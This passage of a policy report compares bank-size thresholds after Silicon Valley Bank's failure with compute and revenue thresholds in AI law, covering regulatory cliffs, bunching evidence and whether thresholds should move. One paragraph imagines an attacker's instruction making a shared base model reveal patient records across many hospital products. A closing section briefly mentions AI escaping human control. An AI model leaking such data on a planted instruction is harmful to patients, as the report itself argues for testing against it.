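Quartz observed that before that weekend the government had treated neither SVB nor Signature Bank, which New York regulators closed on 12 March, as systemically important. The law normally requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund, which would have left large depositors with losses. Officials can set this requirement aside only if following it would seriously harm the economy. On 12 March Powell (2023), then chair of the Fed, wrote to the Treasury secretary that the Fed's governors had unanimously found that it would cause such harm. He cited SVB's uninsured deposits and the "substantial deposit runs occurring at other banks".

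The FDIC then protected every depositor at both banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the losses it absorbed on behalf of uninsured depositors at $16.7 billion. An analysis in *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that protecting them all had probably helped prevent further instability.

SVB's failure was dangerous mainly because depositors elsewhere saw a bank with uninsured deposits and bond losses fail, and wondered whether their own was similar. Losses at banks that had lent money to SVB were a smaller danger. In writing the 2019 rule, regulators had focused on the risk a bank passes on through its size and its links to other banks, and had paid less attention to this kind of contagion. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's 2023 review, wrote that SVB's failure had systemic consequences "not contemplated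 by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework", as Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reported. Gruenberg drew the same lesson in June 2023, saying that banks with more than $100 billion in assets "can pose genuine financial stability risks", according to Insurance Journal (2023).

In *Too Many to Fail*, the legal scholars Jeremy Kress and Matthew Turk extend the argument to much smaller banks. According to a summary in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they argue that even community banks with less than $10 billion in assets can together create systemic risk, because they tend to hold similar assets and depend on similar funding.

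A simple calculation shows why similarity matters. Take five banks, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is

(1/100)^5 = 1 in 10 billion

If the same event, such as a sharp rise in interest rates, would bring down all of them, the chance that they all fail together is 1 in 100. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, so a regulator who assessed each bank separately would see no difference. But banks exposed to the same event are much more likely to fail at once, and the number that fail at once determines whether a panic spreads. Kress and Turk's claim is disputed, and a panic among very small banks would be easier to contain than SVB's because more of their customers fall under the insurance limit.

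### What carries over to AI developers

The closest parallel with AI regulation is the choice of proxy for risk. Total assets put SVB in the same category as banks of similar size with mostly insured deposits, just as a compute threshold can group a weak model with a strong one. Under the earlier rules, a second trigger, foreign exposure, would have put SVB under stricter standards, although foreign business had little to do with its failure. Even a crude second trigger is useful if meeting either one is enough to bring a firm under stricter standards, which supports screening AI developers that exceed a threshold for either compute or research spending.

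Long transition periods would be a bigger problem for AI than for banks because AI capabilities can change faster. SVB met the test for Category IV in June 2021, but its first stress test wasn't due until three years later because the rules gave newcomers a long transition. Moonshot's score on its own hacking test rose from a third to 81% in three months. A transition as long as SVB's would outlast several generations of AI models. Some duties take time to prepare for, such as securing valuable model weights, so a regulator would have to ask for that preparation before a developer reached the threshold.

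A threshold can also make supervisors hesitate to act before a company reaches it. SVB's examiners had legal authority over the bank throughout, but they were reluctant to "pull forward" stricter standards while it was below $100 billion. The American state frontier laws give regulators no such authority below 10^26 operations. If Congress writes a middle tier for developers under that line, it could state that the threshold sets a minimum and that regulators may question a fast-moving company before it gets there.

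SVB's new supervisors found it hard to downgrade the rating their colleagues had just approved, even though the bank had tripled in size. A similar problem could arise when a developer relies on an earlier model's test results, as the EU's "similarly safe" rule sometimes allows, or when a regulator applies the original model's result to a modified version. Such results should expire after a set period, or sooner if there is a large jump in ability.

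Small AI firms can also be dangerous together when they are similar. Suppose 40 software companies each adapt the same open-weight model for hospitals. None has enough revenue to meet a revenue threshold, and none has trained its own model. If an attacker finds an instruction that makes the base model reveal patient records, it may well work on all 40 products on the same day. Size thresholds miss this risk because it comes from the shared model. The more practical remedy is to make the base model's developer responsible for testing it and reporting flaws, and to make sure somebody knows which products depend on it.

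### Where AI developers differ from banks

Banks do most of their damage by failing, and the damage grows with the money they owe. Total assets is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the harm a bank could do, even though it understated the risk at SVB. An AI developer's bankruptcy may hurt only its investors, staff and customers, and a profitable developer can still release a model that helps an attacker. Company size is a weaker proxy for catastrophic risk in AI than in banking, so the banking case for size-based tiers does not apply to AI developers.

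Marginal risk also differs between banking and AI. When one weak bank fails, the others become more fragile, so each additional weak bank adds to the danger. The argument that a trailing developer's model may add almost no risk has no good equivalent in banking, so SVB's failure does not refute it.

Part of the reason for regulating banks heavily also does not apply to AI companies. Insured depositors have little reason to check whether their bank is sound, so the government has to do it for them. No public scheme insures the customers of AI companies, and a bank or government department that buys a model has some reason to examine it. But the people an attacker might harm with the model have no chance to examine it, so this difference weakens the case for supervising ordinary business uses more than it weakens the case for testing dangerous abilities.

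Bank examiners also measure things that accountants have defined. They could calculate SVB's liquidity to a tenth of a percentage point from its monthly reports. Nobody can measure a model's usefulness to a hacker that precisely, and tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons are further behind. If supervisors with figures that good still hesitated for a year, AI regulators with weaker evidence may hesitate longer. That is a reason to decide in advance which test result triggers which duty, as bank rules do with the liquidity ratio, rather than leave each case to an examiner who finds it safer to wait.

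Finally, governments have emergency tools for banks. Officials closed SVB on a Friday and by Sunday evening had promised its customers all their money. A regulator could order a developer to shut off access to a model on its own servers almost as fast. But once the developer has published the weights, governments have no equivalent of a deposit guarantee, and a duty that starts only after the harm is visible comes too late.

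## Regulatory cliffs: what happens when duties jump at a threshold

Silicon Valley Bank's supervision changed all at once when the bank passed $100 billion in assets. Many AI laws and bills would change a developer's duties just as abruptly. A regulatory cliff is a large jump in duties caused by a small move across a threshold. Let C(x) be the yearly cost of a company's duties at size x. There is a cliff at the threshold T if C rises by some amount J as soon as x passes T. With a gradual duty, a tiny increase in size adds only a tiny cost.

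A cliff can make growth unprofitable. If a company earns a profit of m on each dollar of revenue, growing past the threshold leaves it worse off until

x = T + J ÷ m

Suppose the extra duties that California's SB 53 imposes above $500 million in revenue cost $8 million a year, and a developer has a profit margin of 20% before that cost. At $500 million it earns $100 million. One more dollar of revenue brings the $8 million cost, and the developer must reach $540 million before its profit returns to $100 million. Anywhere in between, it would earn more by staying at $500 million.

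If the law instead phased in the same duties, so that their cost rose evenly from nothing at $500 million in revenue to $8 million at $700 million, each extra dollar of revenue in that range would add 4 cents of compliance cost and 20 cents of profit. The company would therefore always gain by growing.

| Revenue | Profit before duties | Profit with a cliff | Profit with a phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|
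| $500 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $501 million | $100.2 million | $92.2 million | $100.16 million |
| $520 million | $104 million | $96 million | $103.2 million |
| $540 million | $108 million | $100 million | $106.4 million |
| $600 million | $120 million | $112 million | $116 million |
| $700 million | $140 million | $132 million | $132 million |

Any phase-in longer than $40 million would remove the trap at this margin. For a company with a 5% margin, the trap would be four times as wide, reaching $660 million, so the phase-in would have to be longer than $160 million.

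Cliffs also leave gaps in protection. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and one trained with 1.01 × 10^26 would be almost indistinguishable in use, yet the American state frontier laws could apply only to the second.

### Estimating costs from bunching

If a threshold makes growth unprofitable, some firms should stop just short of it. Economists call the resulting excess of firms below the line bunching, and they use it to estimate what the duties cost. The number of firms usually falls smoothly as size increases, but a threshold leaves more firms than expected just below the line and fewer just above it. The estimate relies on the largest firm that still prefers to stay below the line, because the profit it loses by staying small must equal what it saves on duties. In the example, that firm would otherwise have had $540 million in revenue. An economist who saw that the gap above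 the line ended there, and knew the 20% margin, could work out the $8 million cost of the duties.

*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) applied this idea to American banks after the Dodd-Frank Act. At $10 billion in assets, a bank had to run yearly stress tests, accept a cap on its debit-card fees, report to the federal consumer finance regulator and set up a risk committee. Further capital and liquidity rules started at $50 billion.

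A study of about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks between 2001 and 2019 found that, after the Dodd-Frank Act, more banks than expected had assets just below the Act's $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. This pattern did not exist before the Act, and it did not appear at $20 billion or $40 billion, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain it. It weakened after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

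Unlike the company in the example, a bank in their model has a most profitable size, and shrinking slightly from it costs very little. The cost of the duties, as a share of yearly profit, is approximately

1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

where d is the natural logarithm of the marginal bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. At the $10 billion line, the marginal bank would have chosen about $11 billion, which makes d about 0.095 and the cost about 0.4% of profit. A small cost can therefore persuade a bank to give up almost a tenth of its size.

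Alvero and colleagues estimated that crossing the $10 billion asset threshold cost banks 0.41% of yearly profit, and that crossing the $50 billion threshold cost a further 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, this came to $4.16 million a year, the pay of about 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates were usually much larger, which is a reason for caution about the costs AI developers predict for themselves, though bank estimates don't directly indicate what it costs to evaluate a model.

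Their simulation also suggested that the Act increased the market share of the largest banks, even though they faced the strictest rules. Medium-sized banks limited their growth to stay below the thresholds, and fewer small banks entered the market.

Evidence also shows that banks slow their growth as they approach a regulatory threshold. A 1995 reform reduced the burden of the Community Reinvestment Act, a law on lending to local communities, for banks that counted as small. Banks with $200 million to $250 million in assets, just under the limit, then cut their asset growth by 4.4 percentage points, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022).

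### French firms at 50 employees

When French companies reach 50 employees, they must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and share profits with their staff. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) examined tax records from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturing firms, and found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

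They also used the number of much larger firms to distinguish a one-time cost at the threshold from a cost for every worker. A one-time cost would produce a cluster of firms at 49 workers and a gap above it, but would barely affect a firm with 500. A cost for every worker would make all larger firms smaller than they would otherwise be. The French data showed both the gap, which ended at about 59 workers, and fewer large firms.

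Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties French firms take on at 50 workers were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The jump at the fiftieth worker was worth only about a fifth of one worker's yearly pay, and most of the burden came from costs that kept rising with each additional employee. Because French wages cannot easily fall to offset these costs, they estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, mainly from unemployment. If wages were fully flexible, the loss would be 1.3%.

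The estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly a firm becomes less productive as it grows. Values taken from or close to earlier research imply a tax of 0.7% to 5.9%. The GDP figure leaves out benefits such as fewer accidents.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether the same threshold discouraged new technology. They matched patents to 182,347 French firms that initially had between 10 and 100 employees. The share of firms with a patent rose steadily with firm size, fell just before the 50-employee mark, and then rose more slowly.

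A second test measured how firms' patenting changed when foreign demand for their products grew for reasons outside their control. Across 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10% increase in market size raised patents by about 1.1%, and larger firms generally responded more. The response was much weaker among firms with 45 to 49 employees, which had the most to lose by growing.

Aghion and colleagues combined these results with a model of growth and estimated that the duties reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%. The evidence for that total is much weaker than the evidence for a dip near the threshold, because the total comes from comparing how steeply patenting rises with size below and above the threshold. The two slopes (1.80 and 1.71) differ by less than the standard error of the first. Other ways of measuring the slopes gave an implied tax on profit of 1% to 5%, compared with 2.6%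 in the main estimate.

The duties discouraged only minor patents. Firms that did innovate tended to aim for a success large enough to justify the extra duties, because a modest one would take them just past 50 employees, where those duties would use up much of the gain.

### Staying small or only reporting it

*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) argues that much of the French bunching comes from under-reporting. Earlier studies used tax records, in which firms declare their own number of employees. When Askenazy and colleagues counted workers from payroll records instead, the spike at 49 disappeared.

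About half of firms below the 50-worker threshold declared fewer workers than they had, but the share jumped to about 70% at 50. Firms with 50 workers were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which brought the declared number to 49. Careless counting would not easily explain this pattern.

Under-reporting on the tax form carried little risk because a wrong number brought no tax penalty, while a false payroll declaration could bring heavy fines. Yet the number on the tax form was often the only one a trade union could look up. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce reached 50, but barely changed when the actual workforce reached 50. Firms that under-reported grew as fast as similar firms that did not. If that is right, the threshold did less damage to growth than Garicano and colleagues estimated,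 and the law protected fewer workers than it was meant to.

Aghion and colleagues replied that the payroll count is also flawed, because it leaves out agency workers, whom the law counts, and as much as 18% of the data on hours are estimates. They also said their method depends mostly on firms well above and below 50, so misreporting near the line should have little effect on the results. They defended the claim that something changes around 50 employees but did not explain why works councils followed the declared number so closely. Some firms probably avoided the duties without staying small.

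Under-reporting is a bigger danger for compute thresholds than for revenue thresholds. Audited accounts make revenue hard to misstate, but training compute is more like the French workforce figure, because the developer counts it. When the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing records could serve the same purpose as the payroll records.

### Whether AI developers bunch

None of these studies covers AI developers, and the few public figures on training compute do not show bunching just below the thresholds. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models were far below 10^26 operations, and DeepSeek V3.2 was well short of the European threshold. A company trying to stop just short of a threshold would probably land closer to it. Better training methods explain these figures at least as well as avoidance does.

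The bunching method would help little here because it needs enough firms to estimate how many would be near the threshold without the law, and at most a few dozen companies train models on this scale. The thresholds are also too new to have produced much of a pattern. A regulator would learn more by asking developers how much compute they had planned for each large run and how much they used. A series of runs cut back to just under 10^26 operations would suggest that developers were avoiding the threshold, even if only three companies were involved.

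Fast growth should weaken the incentive to stay below a revenue line. If Z.ai's revenue, $105 million in 2025, kept doubling every year, it would be $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, and no year's total would fall between $500 million and $540 million. To stay at $500 million in 2028, the company would have to turn away $340 million of sales. At a 20% margin, it would give up $68 million in profit to avoid duties costing $8 million. Many AI developers also lose money and depend on investors who pay for growth, so they have even less reason to hold revenue below the line. An enterprise developer with steady sales is more likely to do so. At 7.7% a year, the average growth rate of the banks that Alvero and colleagues studied, a company would take about a year to grow from $500 million to $540 million.

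A compute threshold works differently because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance and may make only one or two large runs a year. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain in ability. Cutting a planned run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 10^26 would give up about 2% of that gain and save about $5 million in computing costs at 2023 prices. Cutting a run from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 would give up almost half of it. Developers are therefore likely to shrink runs planned slightly above the threshold but unlikely to shrink much larger ones.

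The French finding about ambitious innovation suggests the same pattern. A developer that expects to take on a frontier company's duties has a reason to make its training run large enough to justify them, which would leave few models just above 10^26. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog, mentions anecdotes of banks doing something similar by waiting to cross $10 billion until they could do it with a big merger.

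Developers can also rely more on inputs the law does not count. French firms just below 50 employees had their existing staff work longer hours, about 1,710 a year instead of the expected 1,650, and invested more per worker. A developer below a compute threshold could use distillation, or have its model reason longer when answering. Neither would show up as bunching if the developer's compute ended up far below the threshold.

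### Duties that grow with the company

The most direct remedy is a marginal duty, which applies only to the part of a company's activity above the threshold. Income tax brackets work this way, and regulators can easily do the same with fees, fines and compulsory insurance.

Most safety duties are harder to divide, because a company cannot publish half a risk framework. A regulator could instead expand their scope in stages, for example by requiring an outside test of hacking ability at $500 million in revenue and adding tests for other risks as the company grows. Audits could take place every three years at first and every year later. The EU similarly limits the duties of firms that heavily modify a model to the changes they make.

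A phase-in gives weaker protection in the range where the duties are still increasing. In the worked example, a company with $600 million in revenue would do only half of the required safety work, even if its model was as dangerous as a larger company's. The phase-in also slightly reduces the reward for growth over a long range of revenue, whereas a cliff severely distorts decisions close to the threshold.

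Lawmakers can shrink the cliff without dividing any duty if they apply the cheap duties to every company. If $2 million of the $8 million went on duties that already applied below the threshold, crossing it would add $6 million, and the trap would end at $530 million. Smaller companies would then have to pay the $2 million.

### Later deadlines and longer averages

A transition period gives a company time to hire staff and prepare. Before 2019, French firms had a year to set up a works council, and the year began only after they had employed at least 50 people for 12 months out of the previous three years.

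A one-year grace period does little to reduce the incentive to stay below the threshold, because the duties still last indefinitely. At an interest rate of 10%, paying $8 million at the end of every year is equivalent to paying $80 million today, and delaying the payments by a year reduces that to about $73 million. The main benefit of a grace period is preventing rushed, poor-quality compliance. The drawback is a year with less protection, which matters more for a model that is already on sale than for a company that has merely grown.

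Multi-year averages keep a company from gaining or losing duties because of one unusual year. France went further in 2019, when it made some duties, including profit-sharing, apply only after a company had exceeded the threshold for five consecutive years. A company that fell below the threshold once in that time could restart the five-year count.

Averaging revenue over several years mainly delays duties for a fast-growing developer. If revenue doubles every year, the three-year average is about 58% of the latest figure, so a company would reach an average of $500 million only when its current revenue was about $857 million. That delay may be acceptable for fees, but it makes the average a poor trigger for safety tests. Averaging training compute makes even less sense, because a dangerous model is no safer if the developer's next two runs are small.

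A fixed window also lets companies time their spending to stay below a threshold. The July FRONTIER Act counts AI spending over 36 months, so a developer close to $1 billion could postpone a large purchase until some of its earlier spending no longer counted.

### Smaller steps

Regulators can also replace one large jump with several small ones. The eight American banks most important to the global financial system must hold extra capital, called a surcharge, based on a score for the danger their failure would pose. The surcharge currently rises in steps of 0.5 percentage points. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed steps of 0.1 points, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Under the proposal, a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets that moved up one step would need $1 billion more capital instead of $5 billion.

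The Federal Reserve (2026) listed reducing cliff effects among its aims. It also proposed replacing some measurements taken on a single day each year with averages, so that a temporary change around that day would matter less.

The US banking agencies' proposal would make the steps between surcharges smaller, but it would also change the scoring in the banks' favour. The average surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3%, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). Smaller steps do not require lower surcharges, so lawmakers copying the idea for AI could decide the size of the steps and the overall strictness of the duties separately.

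In the worked example, four steps of $2 million at $500 million, $550 million, $600 million and $650 million would create four traps, each $10 million wide. Together they are as wide as the original trap, but crossing a line would never cost a company more than $2 million, so it would have much less reason to reorganise its business to avoid one.

Small steps work well for capital requirements because a regulator can require any amount of capital. AI duties have fewer natural steps, and each additional compute threshold would lead to another dispute over which operations count toward it. Small steps therefore suit the amount of testing or the frequency of audits better than the decision whether a developer has to test at all.

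### Supervisory discretion

Regulators could also treat the threshold as a presumption and decide hard cases individually, as the EU can for models above or below its training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

Discretion makes bunching less attractive because staying below the line no longer guarantees lighter duties. If a company just under $500 million had a probability p of facing the full duties anyway, holding back would save it only (1 − p) × $8 million on average. At p = 0.5, it would save $4 million, and the trap would end at $520 million.

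Discretion works only if companies believe that the regulator will use it, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were reluctant to act below their threshold. It also gives large companies with good lobbyists a chance to argue their way out of duties, and it makes the law harder to predict for a start-up with no legal department. If the regulator's decisions looked arbitrary, cautious companies might stop growing well below the official line, which would extend the distortion to smaller companies rather than remove it.

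## Should the line move as the frontier moves?

Phase-ins and smaller steps soften the jump in duties at a threshold, but the threshold can still go out of date. Only one known model had crossed 10^26 operations by early 2025, and hundreds may cross that level by 2030. Whether lawmakers should then move the threshold depends on what they want it to do.

An absolute threshold stays at a fixed level of danger, D. A developer has the duty whenever

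capability of its model ≥ D

A relative threshold stays at a fixed distance behind the best models. With a window of 12 months, a developer has the duty whenever

capability of its model ≥ capability of the best model 12 months ago

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), draws a similar distinction between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing should watch the frontier. One that worries about a novice hacking the power grid or making smallpox in a garage has a fixed-capability target, because any model with that ability poses the risk.

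### One ability under both rules

In this example, the ability to build working exploits from start to finish, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, marks the danger level D. The table gives months from the day the leader gains this ability, assuming that each developer's lag behind the leader stays constant.

| Developer | Gains the ability | Duty under the absolute rule | Duty under the 12-month relative rule |
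|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Month 0 | From month 0 | Always |
| Six months behind | Month 6 | From month 6 | Always |
| Thirteen months behind | Month 13 | From month 13 | Never |

Under the relative rule, the developer in the last row never has the duty, even though its model ends up as dangerous as the leader's was in month 0. The rule also stops covering the leader's own model after a year, even if customers still use it.

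The relative rule does better before month 0 because it already covers the leader when nobody yet knows that the ability is coming. It therefore suits duties meant to discover new dangers.

The absolute rule fails in the opposite way, because it eventually covers almost everyone. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

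### How many models will cross 10^26

The American 10^26 line is a rough absolute threshold, measured in compute instead of danger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would exceed it. The paper first estimated the compute used in each year's largest training run from the cost of the computing cluster, hardware performance per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, that compute grows 4.6-fold a year. The paper then used the pattern from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how much smaller other models would be, drew a sample of models for each year, and counted those above the line.

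| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the number of models above the line doubles roughly every year. On the same trend, a line ten times lower, such as the EU's 10^25, reaches the same count about a year and a half sooner. The projection leaves out obscure models and counts models built on the same pretraining run as one, so a law that requires a report on every substantially modified version would produce more reports than the projected count.

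Companies rarely disclose their training compute, which makes the forecast hard to check. The largest runs seem to be roughly on trend. The first model Epoch AI recorded above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. At 4.6-fold growth a year, a run of 10^26 then would become about 1.4 × 10^27 by November 2026, close to David Sacks's estimate that month of about 10^27 for the leading models. But Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that fewer models are keeping pace with the largest ones. If other leading companies are similar, the count at the start of 2027 may be closer to the conservative scenario.

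Counting the models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is also getting harder. To find undisclosed ones, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to have passed that threshold. Such a search would include DeepSeek V3.2, which probably used less compute.

A low count would therefore be poor evidence that few models are dangerous. It would also weaken the argument that lawmakers must raise the line to avoid covering hundreds of developers.

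A relative compute line would keep the number of covered models small. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. But on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. A 10^26 line that rose at the same rate would reach 10^29 operations and exempt a model trained with 5 × 10^28, which is 500 times the present threshold.

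### The case for raising the line

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that the 10^26 threshold was meant to rise over time so that it would affect only a few frontier systems. Regulators could then concentrate on five to ten very large companies, for which compliance would be a small part of the cost of development. Belfield assumed that AI systems' abilities would keep depending mainly on compute, and said that significant improvements in algorithms, which have since occurred, would make his proposals much less compelling.

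Regulators and auditors also have limited staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to assess frontier AI. If the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP reached 235 by 2030, having doubled over the previous year, about 118 would be new. The Future Society's assumptions imply a little over two person-years of evaluation for each, or some 260 person-years in total. That would occupy most of today's specialists for a year, though the workforce can grow and a quick test could exempt many models from full evaluation.

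A better reason to raise the line is that society can prepare. UK AISI calls the time available for this "preparation time", and Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". To defend against hacking, governments could help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and encourage companies to build the newest models into defensive software. To defend against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, fund vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Toner offers these ideas as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

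*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) bases a similar view on the growing number of developers. It argues that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as more companies can build advanced AI, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. It urges governments to also work on reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

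### Why a better rival does not make a model safer

The main objection to a relative threshold is that danger depends on what a model can do, not on its rank, which is also the premise behind equal duties. A better new model makes an older one less dangerous only if defenders use the new one. Toner accepts that this sometimes works but treats it as only one part of adaptation. Better defences would give a regulator a reason to relax the duty, but a relative threshold relaxes it as the frontier advances, whether or not anyone has prepared.

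The buffer also depends on what followers do. It ends when a developer, usually one behind the frontier, releases a model that has the ability but lacks effective safeguards. Exempting followers because society has time to prepare would therefore shorten that time. Toner herself supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and better forecasts to allow earlier preparation. Requiring followers to test their models and notify a public institute before releasing the weights is consistent with both.

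She acknowledges limits to her argument. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also restricts the argument to misuse and is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. The newest models matter most for that risk, which is a reason to keep a relative threshold for some duties alongside an absolute one for known dangers.

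### Ways to update a threshold

| Method | Who moves the line | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Advances in algorithms and hardware |
| EU rebuttal | The Commission, for one model at a time | Distance from the most advanced models |
| California's yearly reassessment | The legislature, if it acts on the findings | Whatever legislators choose |
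| Federal rulemaking | An agency, after public comment | Whatever Congress allows |
| 12-month window | Nobody, because it moves by itself | The best models of a year ago |
| Center for Data Innovation's proposal | CAISI, in consultation with companies | Capabilities relevant to the risks |

The EU AI Act gives the Commission the most explicit power to move the line. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. However, these improvements can support opposite changes. Cheaper hardware lets more companies pass 10^25, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only a few of them. But if the aim is to cover every dangerous model, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute.

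The rebuttal works faster because it needs no change in the law. But it applies the wrong test for a known danger, because a model can trail the most advanced ones and still be able to attack a hospital.

California must reassess its definitions each year, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the number. Federal agencies can usually change their own rules after inviting comment, but they can't change a number that Congress has written into a statute. Even a fairly quick rulemaking is slow compared with AI development. The FDIC proposed changes to bank thresholds in July 2025, and they took effect about five months later, in January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 were also about five months apart.

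A time window avoids these delays. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo would fall inside that window, and some models that run on a single gaming card might too. But Brundage and colleagues limit their auditing proposal to closed-weight models because open-weight models raise different problems.

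Brundage and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the window. If progress slowed, very few systems would remain within it. For example, if the best score rises by 20 points a year, a model 15 points behind is covered, but if the rise slowed to 10 points a year, the same gap would put the model outside. The definition also considers only general ability, so it would miss a system trained on specialised data that was dangerous in one field and mediocre in the rest. They suggest adding separate thresholds for specific risks, any one of which would trigger an audit, and letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions.

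The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would address the flaws of using compute as a proxy, and CAISI already tests models for hacking ability. But the think tank also wants the category to stay small. If 100 developers had models that could help make a biological weapon, CAISI could not cover them all and keep the category small, so Congress would have to say in advance which aim comes first.

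### How bank regulators are updating their thresholds

Bank regulators have faced the same choice for longer. Many of their thresholds are fixed in dollars and went unchanged for decades. According to Bowman (2026), the thresholds for reporting large cash transactions and suspicious activity have not changed since regulators set them. Inflation therefore brought smaller banks and transactions under rules that had not originally covered them.

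The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* ties thresholds in some of the agency's own rules to inflation. The agency raised most of these thresholds from 1 January 2026 to make up for past inflation, and it will adjust them automatically every two years, or sooner if consumer prices rise by more than 8% after the last adjustment. It chose two years as a compromise because frequent changes make banks review their compliance too often and rare ones come as a shock.

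Most of the more than 100 comments were favourable, and most came from community banks, which stood to gain. Some critics said automatic changes would make it harder for a bank to predict whether it would cross a threshold the next year. Others said that indexing an arbitrary threshold only preserves the mistake, and one warned that many small adjustments could add up to deregulation.

The Fed is moving in the same direction but has not finished. Banking Dive reported that in January 2026 Bowman proposed adjusting thresholds by nominal GDP, which includes inflation and economic growth. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculated that this would raise the Fed's bank tiers by 41.8% and move five banks out of Category III. The $100 billion line would become about $142 billion. Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in 2020 but did not pass $142 billion until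 2021.

By December the Fed was working on a proposal to index the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Bowman had also announced plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Congress has raised one threshold directly. Under a new housing law, banks with up to $6 billion in assets, instead of $3 billion, can qualify for an examination every 18 months rather than every 12 (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*).

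A bank threshold indexed to inflation is absolute, because its real value stays constant, while one indexed to GDP is relative to the size of the economy. A relative threshold makes some sense for banks, since the failure of a $100 billion bank does less damage to a larger economy. It makes much less sense for AI misuse, where the number of potential victims does not depend on how capable the best model is.

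Indexing a compute threshold to a constant danger would also push it the other way. A dollar buys less each year, so a dollar threshold has to rise to stay in the same place. An operation buys more capability each year, so a compute threshold has to fall:

new threshold = old threshold ÷ (yearly gain in efficiency)^years

If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a line of 10^26 operations would need to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years to keep pace, low enough to cover DeepSeek V3.2. The FDIC can rely on a price index that the government publishes monthly, but AI has no agreed official index of efficiency, and companies would dispute every estimate. Regulators would therefore do better to index only dollar thresholds automatically.

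California's $500 million revenue line is a good candidate for inflation adjustment, because it is meant to identify companies that can afford more duties. At 3% inflation, an unchanged line would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years.
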